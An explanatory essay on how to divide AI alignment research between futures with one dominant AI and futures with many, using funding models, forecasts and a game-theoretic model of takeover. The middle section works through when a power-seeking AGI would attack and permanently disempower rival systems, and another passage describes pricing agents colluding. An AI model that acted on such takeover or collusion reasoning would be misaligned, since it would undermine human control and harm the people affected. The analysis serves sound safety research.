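# Dividing AI Alignment Research Between Futures With One Powerful AI and Futures With Many

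## What does it mean to hedge alignment research against the number of powerful AIs?

Hedging alignment research against the number of powerful AIs means choosing a mix of research so that some of it will still be useful if the best guess about that number is wrong. Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them want. Nobody knows whether one AI system will come to hold decisive power over the future or whether many systems will compete and cooperate. Some research would be useful in either case, and some mainly in one. A foundation with a fixed alignment budget to spend this year has to choose before the answer is known, as does a researcher deciding what to work on for the next five years.

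The terms for the two outcomes come from international relations. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future unipolar if a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) shapes it, and multipolar if several superintelligences shape it through their cooperation or conflict. The extreme unipolar case is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could block any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing could thwart, a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a world whose cultures had all converged on the same values. Bostrom added that a singleton may contain an enormous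 variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A singleton could therefore include a very large number of AI systems.

### How many of what?

People who ask how many powerful AIs there will be may be counting AI systems, the companies that develop them, the principals (the people or organisations on whose behalf a system acts) or political blocs, and these counts can differ.

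The number of AI systems can be far larger than the number of developers. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI had the hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They took the amount of text that the company's GPT-5 model produced in a day, about 19 trillion tokens (the word-fragments in which a language model reads and writes), and divided it by estimates of how many tokens equal a human working day. The estimate is very uncertain and covers only tasks the model could already do, but even its low end implies one developer with hundreds of thousands of workers. Whether those workers count as one AI depends on what they are doing. It would be natural to call them one if every copy pursued the same goal, but in ordinary commercial use each copy works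 for a different customer, so the principals (those the AI acts for) number in the millions.

Counting blocs can give a different number from counting companies or AI systems. Five rival companies look multipolar, but if all five are in a country whose government can direct them in a crisis, there may be only one power that matters. Humanity could also be united behind a single institution while its AI systems have split into camps. The number can change over time, say from a dozen laboratories to one winner, so a forecast of polarity should specify the period it covers.

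The number that matters for a research budget depends on the research being funded. Treaty research depends mainly on the number of blocs, while research on how AI agents bargain or fail together depends on the number of systems that interact. A single company running 7 million copies of an AI would have plenty of interacting systems. Someone who puts 80% on a unipolar future, meaning one dominant company, has therefore said little about whether research on many interacting systems will be useful.

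### Research on one system and research on many

Single-agent alignment research tries to make one AI system do what its principal wants. An AI assistant fails at this if a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to a wedding and it books one that lands after the ceremony. The research aims to prevent such failures at every scale, up to systems capable of irreversible damage. Much of it concerns intent alignment, the narrower property that the system is trying to do what the principal wants, even if it sometimes makes mistakes.

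Two petrol stations on the same road might each let a program set prices, with instructions to earn as much as possible. Each program learns that the other will match any price cut, so both settle on a high price. Both owners get what they asked for, but drivers pay more, and an inspector who looked at either program alone might find no fault in it. Multi-agent safety is research on risks that arise when AI systems interact, including collusion like this, conflict, and failures that spread from one system to the next. It overlaps with cooperative AI, which is research on how to help AI systems and their users reach outcomes that benefit everyone involved.

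*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) offers a finer set of labels. It treats the use of AI as delegation and labels each case by the number of humans, then the number of AI systems. In single/single delegation, one person, or one organisation that acts much like a person, hands a task to one system, as the traveller did. A warehouse firm with a fleet of robots is single/multi, one traffic-control system that answers to a whole city is multi/single, and the petrol stations are multi/multi.

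Critch and Krueger illustrate single/single delegation with a chief executive, Alice, and an employee, Bob. Alice needs some grasp of how Bob works (comprehension), a way to tell him what she wants (instruction), and the power to revoke his building access or dismiss him if he goes badly wrong (control). With several Alices and several Bobs, the word "alignment" becomes ambiguous. A group of AI systems could count as aligned when each one serves its own principal, or only when the group as a whole behaves well. The petrol stations are aligned in the first sense but not, at least from the drivers' point of view, in the second. Critch and Krueger organised their report around delegation partly to avoid this ambiguity.

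### Marginal value and hedging

A funder comparing the two kinds of research needs to know their marginal value, which is the good done by the next dollar or year of labour. The usual tool for estimating this is the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014.

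The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses that version, with "scale" for importance and "solvability" for tractability. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, scale is how good it would be to solve the whole problem, solvability is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve, and neglectedness depends on how much effort the problem already receives. Written as ratios, the three multiply so that the middle terms cancel:

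good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The last ratio measures neglectedness. One more researcher enlarges a field of 20 people by 5% and a field of 2,000 by 0.05%. If the two fields were equally important and equally tractable, the extra researcher would do a hundred times as much good in the smaller one. Returns diminish as a field grows because people take the best opportunities first.

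80,000 Hours warn that a narrowly defined problem tends to score better than a broad one, so "collusion among trading agents" could look more pressing than "AI alignment" merely because its definition is narrower. They also warn about overlooking indirect effort. Companies that sell AI agents have commercial reasons to stop those agents interfering with one another, and a count of safety researchers leaves out that work. Neglect alone also doesn't determine a problem's priority. In *Strategic Cause Selection*, the large grant-maker Coefficient Giving reports that over a decade it came to place significantly more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to judge in advance, and that it will enter a crowded field if the problem is big enough.

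The idea of hedging comes from finance. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* describes a wheat farmer who expects to harvest 100 bushels, has costs of $550 and faces a price between $4 and $8 per bushel. The farmer makes $50 if the price is $6 but loses $150 if it is $4. If the farmer also bets on a low price, winnings from the bet offset losses on the harvest, so income varies less. Carrying an umbrella on a hike with a 10% chance of rain follows the same logic.

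Suppose a funder thinks a multipolar future is 70% likely. The funder could back the likelier future by putting the whole budget into multi-agent safety, or hedge by spending a quarter of it on work that matters mainly if a single system dominates. Neither choice changes the probability of a multipolar future. Some people do want to spend money on changing that probability, which is different from hedging. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, for example, tentatively judge multipolar futures safer for humanity and recommend interventions that would make them more likely.

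Hedging research differs from financial hedging in one way that favours spreading out. A farmer who hedges pays for protection, because the trader on the other side of the bet expects a profit, but research has no such counterparty. With diminishing returns, the first few projects on an unpopular scenario can do more good than the thousandth on the popular one, in which case spreading effort raises the expected good as well as lowering the risk. *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?* recounts how the economist Robin Hanson used this argument to defend his work on a future of whole brain emulations, which are human minds copied into computers. When critics told him that ordinary AI was more likely, Hanson replied that perhaps a hundred times as many people were working on it, and that it was probably not a hundred times as likely. How far a funder should still lean towards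 the more likely scenario depends on how fast returns fall and how good the forecast is.

Whether research spending is a hedge also depends on whose portfolio is being considered. If most other funders support single-agent alignment, a small foundation that spends everything on multi-agent safety has a concentrated portfolio itself but leaves the field as a whole better hedged. Research that is useful whether there is one powerful AI or many, sometimes called a robust agenda, removes the need to choose between the two futures, but only to the extent that it really is useful in both.

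### How the question arose

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He saw a long historical trend towards larger units of social organisation, and he thought a breakthrough in AI might give one agency a lead that it could use to stop others catching up. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) also discussed multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes over the world. *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, explains that predicting such a world also requires information about how agents interact. The guide notes that the book gave these outcomes little space, but says this probably reflected no wider consensus that a singleton was likelier or more important. It names Hanson as perhaps the loudest voice for the opposite view.

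Critch and Krueger's report made interaction part of a technical research programme, with 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They list twelve under single/single delegation and four under multi/multi, but this count understates how much of the research bears on groups of systems, because they file any direction with several uses under the simplest relevant heading. In one of their extinction scenarios, autonomous corporations gradually build an economy that can run and expand without people, and nobody in particular is responsible for having deployed it.

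The report's central claim on polarity is the "multiplicity thesis". Critch and Krueger argue that soon after someone learns to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, incentives will push towards many. Outsiders will want a share of control, and the creators may disagree about how to use the system. The creators can also make money by selling copies, while rival research groups will try to reproduce what it does. These pressures are all plausible, and several are familiar from other technologies. The thesis leaves open the case in which the first system, or its owner, moves fast enough to prevent others from emerging.

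Critch and Krueger present both sides of whether society needs technical preparation for a world of many AI systems or could improvise. An optimist can cite the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, fourteen years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and can expect similar diplomacy over AI. A pessimist can cite the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of the trading algorithms of competing firms. One treaty and one crash cannot establish how often coordination succeeds, and Critch and Krueger don't claim that they can. They make the value judgement that it is wise to think through multi/multi problems in technical detail before the world needs the solutions. This is a reason to do some research on these problems, but it doesn't help decide how much.

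Critch and Krueger also describe how the simpler research could backfire. Progress on single/single delegation should help later research on many systems, but a breakthrough may also lead developers to release several systems at once, each serving a different party, before anyone has studied how those systems will affect one another. They see the danger as letting one line of research get too far ahead of the other. The report uses the term "hedged portfolio" to cover more than polarity, because the reasons for pursuing some of its 29 directions conflict with the reasons for pursuing others, and Critch and Krueger decline to rank them. In a September 2020 interview, however, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch named what he considered the likeliest source of existential risk. It was the externalities,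 or harms to third parties, of many AI systems and their backers competing where industry has no natural incentive to deal with the problem.

In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* (2021), Addison told readers of the EA Forum that he had for years expected a fast takeoff, a rapid jump to very powerful AI, and therefore a unipolar world. He knew roughly what to do in that world: get the leading laboratories worried about safety, and solve alignment as rigorously as possible, since there would be only one attempt. He had since become at least half-persuaded of a slower, multipolar path, where he had much less idea what to do. Rigour seemed somewhat less essential there, and competition that erodes safety standards seemed much more threatening. Addison's question ties the speed of AI progress to the number of powerful systems, but the two can vary separately, since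 a slow race may still end with one winner. According to *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), most alignment research is still framed around getting one superintelligent system to pursue goals compatible with human ones.

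## Will there be one powerful AI system or many?

The number of powerful AI systems will depend mostly on how fast AI can improve itself, how far ahead the leader is when that starts, how quickly rivals can copy the leader, and what governments do. A long head start and rapid self-improvement favour one system, quick copying favours many, and governments could push either way.

### Head starts, copying and governments

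A close race can still end with one winner if progress speeds up near the finish. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from Bostrom in which a project needs a year to take its AI from human level to strong superintelligence and starts six months before its nearest rival. The project takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to finish. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, three months before the rival reaches its own crossover. If progress were steady, the rival would be halfway to strong superintelligence when the leader finished, and might be able to respond.

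The leading project's head start depends partly on how many projects there are, because having more projects leaves smaller gaps between each one and the next. It also depends on whether ability grows smoothly or in unpredictable jumps, since one project may make a jump long before the next does. Followers can close a gap by hiring the leader's staff or by training models on the outputs of the leader's models, a technique called distillation.

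A government could merge its country's laboratories into one national project, or restrict chip exports and so split AI development into separate national efforts. It can also act on a single company. The newsletter *DiffusionGemma breaks 1,000 tokens/second* reports that Anthropic closed its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 after the US government intervened. The episode showed that a government can affect whether a leading model stays on the market, though it didn't eliminate a competitor, since newer versions of Fable were among the leading models again by the autumn.

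### A model of the first attack

In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft for comment, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how likely a unipolar outcome is if at least one artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They use "AGI" only for systems that plan strategically, seek power and can improve themselves. They reason that such a system would want to disable potential rivals before they could interfere with its plans, and that a rival would want to protect itself first.

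Their model compares three lengths of time. Lag time is how far the second system's development is behind the first's. Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers an undefended rival. Defence time is how long the rival needs to make itself safe. The leader wins, and the outcome is unipolar, if:

attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, the rival is 15 days behind and its defence takes 3 days. The rival is safe on day 18, well before the attack would finish on day 30. Allowing for a few days' uncertainty in these figures, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance of a unipolar outcome at about 0.3%. If the rival is 60 days behind and an attack takes only 6, the chance is close to 100%.

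The inequality favours the leader, because a defender who works as fast as the attacker still has to make up the lag. A unipolar outcome follows whenever defence takes longer than attack, even if the two systems start together. It also follows whenever the lag is longer than the attack time, since the attack then comes before the rival has finished developing. In one worked example, the lag is probably months, while attack and defence take days. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign a probability to each ordering of the three times, and the orderings that guarantee a unipolar outcome add up to 92%. The 92% figure illustrates the method and isn't a forecast.

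But they make a provisional case that both of the leader's advantages are likely. On computer security, they point out that if attacker and defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attack will succeed. A defender is safe only with enough resources to find nearly all the flaws. Recent evidence fits the first half of this argument. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Defenders therefore need time to deliver a repair as well as to write it.

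The inequality does not depend on the speed of self-improvement, which conflicts with Bostrom's example. One reason is that the model gives both systems the same development time. Another is that it assumes an attack always works against an undefended rival and never against a defended one, so a larger gap in ability makes no difference. Bostrom's version seems more realistic, because a defence that holds against a slightly stronger attacker may fail against a much stronger one.

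In later versions of the model, the systems choose whether to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving the rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 40. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in six. If retaliation lowered the value of a failed attack to −200, the chance would have to be above five in six. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attacks in most cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

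Uncertainty about who is ahead makes attack less attractive. A system that may be behind risks being attacked while it is still preparing its own attack, so it has more reason to defend. Extra rivals also make attack less attractive, because the leader must beat every one of them. A leader with an independent 92% chance of beating each of five rivals would have only a 66% chance of beating all five.

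The model covers a single round of conflict and assumes that the systems can't avoid it by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that a leading system could accept a concession and attack anyway. They accept that large gains from trade might give that system a reason to honour the agreement, which would favour a multipolar outcome.

### How close the race is in late 2026

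The leading laboratories are close together on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI ability into one scale. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported 166 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) noted that by November the companies' newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places.

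Which model is ahead also depends on the task. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but also finds it weak at software engineering. A lead in the skills that speed up AI research probably matters more than a lead in law or finance in determining whether one system will dominate.

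Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the frontier. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months, or 8 ECI points, between January and May 2026. Conversions between points and time are rough, since 8 points would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year. The lag is longer in some fields. In August the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for cyber capabilities, and in October Epoch AI estimated six to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

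Although the race between companies looks very close, the race between countries is less so. Epoch AI reported that American developers built every model that led the index from 2023 to about the end of 2025, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

None of this settles whether the future will be multipolar. A seven-week lead is short by commercial standards but long if a decisive attack takes six days. If the lag is 50 days and defence takes 10, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality gives a unipolar outcome whenever an attack takes less than 60 days. Nobody has measured how long it would take to disempower a rival permanently. Breaking into a company's network might take days, but disabling a company with data centres in several countries and government backing could take far longer. When the lead changes often and differs by field, each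 laboratory also has reason to doubt that it is ahead, which favours defence in the model.

A multipolar period could also end without an attack if companies merged, a government took them over, or one laboratory pulled ahead once AI did most of its research. In the model, a multipolar result means only that nobody won the first round. The index could also miss a hidden lead, because it ranks models that outsiders have been able to test.

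### General ability in a network of lesser systems

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general ability may first appear in a network of agents that each lack it, rather than in a single system built by one laboratory. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

They give the example of a financial report that no single agent could produce alone. Agent A takes the job and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A writes up the results. Patchwork AGI would be this arrangement on a much larger scale, covering every kind of task that people can routinely do.

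The main argument for the hypothesis is economic. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper models that are good enough, and developers supply specialised ones. Shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, let agents find each other and pass work along. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse if connecting agents remains costly, and to grow quickly if the cost falls nearly to zero. The change could also be sudden if someone introduces a much better orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks to agents.

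A patchwork AGI might go unnoticed for a while. It would be a network that formed without a plan, so no developer could test it the way a laboratory can test a single model before release. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

The hypothesis depends on single models having gaps that other agents can fill. Tomašev and colleagues' evidence comes from models of 2025 and earlier. The best single models have since become far more capable, but they still have gaps. Hong reported that none of six models, including the top two on the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. If one model eventually does everything well, cost would be the main remaining reason to divide work among agents.

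Power could still be concentrated in a patchwork. Its agents could all be copies of one model, which Tomašev and colleagues consider an advantage because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. One company might own all the agents, or own the orchestrator that the rest depend on. The hypothesis therefore gives more reason to expect that many AI systems will interact than that many companies or countries will share power.

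### Putting a probability on polarity

Several of these writers lean one way but don't give a number that a funder could use. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not, which implies a probability above 50%, but he gives no date. Tomašev and colleagues call the emergence of AGI from interacting agents "highly plausible". The post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* invites readers to take decentralised futures more seriously. It reports that most scenarios with short timelines lean heavily towards centralisation, but treats the relative likelihood of centralised and decentralised futures as an open question.

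These statements also concern different things, since Bostrom was writing about the eventual political order and Tomašev and colleagues about how general ability first appears. They could both be right if a patchwork of agents came first and a singleton later. A more useful forecast would answer a precise question, such as whether a single company will control more than half of the world's AI computing power in 2035 if AI can do nearly all AI research by 2032.

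### Which outcome would be safer?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally estimate that a unipolar outcome is more likely than a multipolar one, but they think a multipolar outcome would be safer.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people are more likely to survive if there are many powerful AI systems than if there is only one. Their argument starts from a thought experiment in which each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about 10% of them will be aligned, so some powerful systems will advocate for humanity.

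The expected share of power held by aligned systems is 10% whether there is one system or many, provided that aligned systems are as powerful as the others. The actual share would vary less with many systems, so the argument depends on how large a share humanity needs. If aligned systems with 5% of the power could protect people, a large population of systems would make survival nearly certain, compared with a 10% chance with one system. If they needed 20%, a large population would almost certainly fall short, and a single system would offer a better chance of survival.

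The example also works only if each system's chance of being aligned is largely independent of the others'. If ten systems each have an independent 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one is aligned. But laboratories use similar training methods and learn from one another's models, so a flaw in one system may well be present in all. In the extreme case, either every system is aligned or none is, and the chance that at least one is aligned stays at 10%. More varied systems would be more independent, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that variety could make it harder to align them all with the same technique.

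Aligned systems may also end up with less than their share of power. Safety constraints could make them slightly less capable (the "alignment tax"), and competition could then shrink their share over time. It is also unclear whether the other 90% would tolerate them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare humanity to a small state that gains influence by joining a coalition, but coalitions rely on promises, and their model assumes that powerful systems can't be trusted to keep bargains. If a leading AI would break a bargain with a slightly weaker one, people have little reason to expect better treatment.

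Even well-aligned systems could fight on behalf of different principals, with humanity as a casualty. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that frequent, lasting conflict could reverse their conclusion. They are also cautious about encouraging more AGI projects, which would shorten the leader's head start but make it harder for humanity to decide against building such systems or to detect and disable dangerous ones. They are more confident about finding and repairing software flaws automatically, which would help rivals defend themselves and protect people from a misaligned system.

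*Multipolar AI is Underrated* reaches a similar preference because of the dangers of concentrated power, concluding that many systems might be the lesser evil. A single controlling organisation could make its own values permanent, and the chance to control it would attract ruthless people. It would also be a single point of failure, and it would probably test its systems less thoroughly than a field of competitors and outsiders would. The post comes from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI.

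The best reply is that powerful AI could put engineered pandemics or crippling cyberattacks within reach of many groups, a risk that the post itself lists. Safety would then depend on the worst of those groups. If each of 100 groups had a 0.1% chance per year of launching a catastrophic attack, the yearly risk would be about 10%, and a catastrophe within twenty years would be more likely than not. Adding well-behaved systems would help only if they could stop the others. Some of the dangers that the post attributes to a single power also arise before that power exists. For example, rivals might attack pre-emptively to prevent a takeover, which they could do only before it was complete.

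The strength of this reply depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. The post proposes technical protections, such as software built from isolated parts so that a break-in to one can't spread to the others, and encryption that would let organisations train AI together without exposing their data. It acknowledges that the encryption isn't yet practical for large AI systems. If these protections fell short, someone would need the power to stop any group from launching a catastrophic attack. A body with that power might qualify as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even with millions of independent AI systems under it, and it would be open to the same corruption the post warns about.

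## How should effort be split when the outcome is uncertain?

The best split depends on how much good each kind of research would do, how likely it is to matter, and how quickly its returns fall as more people join. A simple model can combine these three factors.

### A model with two kinds of work

Let A be the number of people working on single-agent alignment and M the number working on multi-agent safety. Alignment work helps in every future, with weight a. Multi-agent work helps only in multipolar futures, which have probability q, and its weight in those futures is m. The weights compare how much good one more person does in each field when the fields are the same size. For example, if a is 1, m is 0.2 and the future is sure to be multipolar, one more person in multi-agent safety does a fifth as much good as one more in alignment.

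The model also assumes logarithmic returns, which means that every doubling of a field adds the same amount of good. Growing a field from 10 people to 20 adds as much as growing it from 100 to 200. The expected value of all the work is then:

value = a ln A + q m ln M

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The split is at its best when the next person would do equal good in either field, because otherwise moving somebody across would raise the total. With logarithmic returns, one more person adds the field's weight divided by the number of people already in it. That is a/A in alignment and qm/M in multi-agent safety. Setting the two equal gives M/A = qm/a, and so:

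best share for M = qm ÷ (a + qm)

In words, each field should have people in proportion to its expected weight.

In an illustrative field of 600 people with a = 1, m = 0.2 and q = 0.6, multi-agent work has an expected weight of 0.12, so its best share is 0.12 ÷ 1.12, or 10.7%, which is about 64 people. If only 10 people do multi-agent work now, one more person adds 0.12 ÷ 10 = 0.012 there, compared with 1 ÷ 590 = 0.0017 in alignment, or about seven times as much. If q is 0.3, the best share falls to 5.7%, or 34 people, and the next person adds 3.5 times as much in multi-agent work as in alignment.

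Because the share is small and the ratio is large, people can easily misunderstand each other when one is thinking of the share and the other of the ratio. Someone can consistently think that alignment deserves nearly nine-tenths of the field and that the next recruit should work on something else.

The gain from getting the split right is moderate. Moving from 10 people to 64 would do as much good as adding 12%, or about 72 people, to the whole field in its present proportions. The first ten people to move would bring just over half of that gain.

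Projects differ in whether they depend on the number of AI systems, companies or blocs, so q has to be based on the count relevant to the project. For work on how AI agents interact, q should be higher than the chance that several companies share power.

### If returns fall faster or slower

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *The law of logarithmic returns* that logarithmic returns are a good first approximation in any area with many unlike problems. The reasoning is that the problems vary enormously in how much effort they take and people solve the easiest ones first, so each further batch of solutions takes a multiple of the effort the last one took. In the United States, for example, the number of newly approved drugs rose roughly linearly while the resources used to develop them grew exponentially.

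Cotton-Barratt expects the law to fail at the start of a field, where returns may be higher, and at the end, where they may be lower. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, by Wagner-Döbler, provides some evidence about the start. It used publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics and found logarithmic returns except in the early phases, where a square root fitted better. With square-root returns, four times the effort gives twice the results. The paper measured progress by the number of first-rate contributors, which Cotton-Barratt doubts is a good proxy.

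In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a rough, intuitive guess that once a cause such as AI risk was receiving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much.

With the same weights and q = 0.6, these curves give very different answers:

| How returns behave in both fields | Best number in multi-agent safety, of 600 | Value of one more person there, relative to alignment, if 10 do it now |
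|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.1 |
| Square root (4 times the effort, twice the results) | 9 | 0.9 |
| Karnofsky's guess (10 times the effort, twice the results) | 28 | 2.1 |
| Logarithmic | 64 | 7.1 |

If research returns grow with the square root of effort, the ten people already working on multi-agent safety are slightly too many. The case for expanding the field therefore depends heavily on returns to alignment research having fallen a long way. People who argue about multipolar futures seldom discuss whether they have.

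The curves may also differ between the fields. Suppose a funder has reviewed the available projects and is confident that the next person in multi-agent safety is worth seven times as much today. If returns there fall only as a square root while alignment stays logarithmic, the advantage lasts longer and the best number rises from 64 to about 214. Slowly falling returns favour the smaller field if the funder is judging today's projects, but count against it if the funder is comparing two fields of equal size.

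A field may also need a minimum number of people to achieve anything. Researchers need colleagues to check their work, and a handful of isolated people may produce papers that nobody builds on. The logarithmic formula leaves this out, since it makes the first person in an empty field infinitely valuable. Suppose instead that multi-agent safety achieves nothing below some minimum number of people and has logarithmic returns above it. With q = 0.6, the best plan is still 64 people as long as the minimum is below about 25. If the minimum is higher, the best plan is to have nobody in the field, because reaching the minimum would cost more than the field would then deliver. With q = 0.3, the cut-off is about 13. If such a minimum exists, an eleventh person could add nothing, and a funder should either pay for a whole group or stay out.

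*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast funders should spend. In the model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A funder with a tenth of the assumed $4 billion does best to save until it can afford the steep part, while one with ten times that sum does best to spend much faster.

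### One funder's budget and the whole field's

The 10.7% in the worked example is a target for the whole field, and a small funder that copied it would do much less good than it could. Suppose a foundation can pay for six people on top of the 600. If it copied the ideal split, it would fund 5.4 people in alignment and 0.6 in multi-agent safety. In the model, putting all six into multi-agent safety does more than three times as much good, because the field is so far from its target. A funder that could add 300 people would need to fund both areas. The ideal for a field of 900 is about 96 people in multi-agent safety, so it should put 86 of its 300 there and the rest in alignment.

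Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued for thinking at the level of the field. Nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, so research teams should start from different assumptions to ensure that at least some of them are right. In her view, a line of research is worth including if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She valued the controversial work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute partly because no other group shared its assumptions. Her list of assumptions includes how closely future systems will resemble present ones and whether designers will build them as one piece or from separate modules, but not how many AI systems there will be. Her test applies easily to that number too, and it implies that somebody should prepare for each plausible polarity. The weights are needed to decide how many people should prepare for each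 one.

If every donor gives to the best remaining opportunity, the group's money ends up spread across several charities even if each donor gives to only one. *Should you only donate to one charity?*, by Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, describes donors filling one charity's needs, then the next one's, and so on. This works only if donors can see what the others have done. *Philanthropic coordination*, an entry on the EA Forum, gives the example of two donors who each have $10,000 and like the same two charities, each of which can use only $10,000. If the donors choose at random without talking, there is a 50% chance that one charity gets all the money and the other gets nothing. Similarly, if ten foundations each noticed that multi-agent safety was short of 54 people and each funded 54 posts, they would create 540 posts.

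The good a grant does also depends on how other funders react. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* points out that if a funder leaves a gap open, somebody else may fill it later, and if the funder fills it, the money others would have spent there becomes free for something else. If they put that money into alignment, the grant adds less to multi-agent safety than its size suggests. To account for this, a comment on *Effective altruism and free riding* proposes working out the ideal allocation for the whole world and then supporting whatever falls furthest short of it.

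Individual researchers face the same choice but have less freedom, because they lose some of their skill when they switch fields. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to consider their comparative advantage, meaning what they do well relative to others who could fill the same jobs. With the ratio at seven, an alignment researcher should stay in alignment if they would be less than a seventh as productive in multi-agent safety. Most people would keep more than a seventh of their productivity, but some specialists wouldn't.

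### Diversifying without being cautious

Investors diversify because losing everything would hurt them much more than doubling their money would help. Karnofsky argues that philanthropists have no such reason, since failing to do any good has no special penalty comparable to bankruptcy. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, goes further and argues that people who choose on behalf of others should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare. He thinks the persuasive reasons for splitting donations apply to large grant-making institutions, not to typical donors.

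The funder in the model is risk-neutral. It splits the 600 people between alignment and multi-agent safety because of diminishing returns, not as a hedge. The eleventh person in multi-agent safety adds 0.012, but the sixty-fifth adds less than 0.002, by which point another person in alignment would add as much. With constant returns, the funder would put everyone into alignment.

Wanting to hedge doesn't by itself favour either field. Caution could even lower the share for multi-agent safety, because alignment work helps in both futures while multi-agent work is wasted if one system dominates. A funder who cared only about the worst case in the model would put nobody into multi-agent safety. But if multipolar futures start out much more dangerous, a cautious funder would put more people into multi-agent safety to protect against them.

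### Minimax regret

In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, the economist Charles Manski (2009) uses minimax regret to make decisions without relying on any probabilities. Regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. The rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

In one of his examples, a school district knows that its present curriculum leads pupils to complete an average of 2.7 grades of high school in four years. A new preparatory programme could lead to anything from 0 to 4. The share of pupils who should get the new programme is:

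(best case for new − known result of old) ÷ (best case for new − worst case for new)

That comes to (4 − 2.7) ÷ (4 − 0), or 32.5%. The rule splits the pupils even though returns are constant, whereas someone maximising expected value would assign them all to the same option. According to *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (Manski, 2009), the rule still gives a split in a large class of problems where returns aren't constant. *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (Manski, 2008) makes an exception for large fixed costs, which raise the same minimum-size problem as before.

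The rule assigns about 40 of the 600 researchers to multi-agent safety. In hindsight, the best choice would be to have all 600 in alignment if the future turns out unipolar, or 100 in multi-agent safety if it turns out multipolar. Assigning about 40 minimises the largest possible regret, since the regrets in the two futures are then equal. This calculation doesn't use q. A funder maximising expected value would also choose 40 if it put the chance of a multipolar future at 36%.

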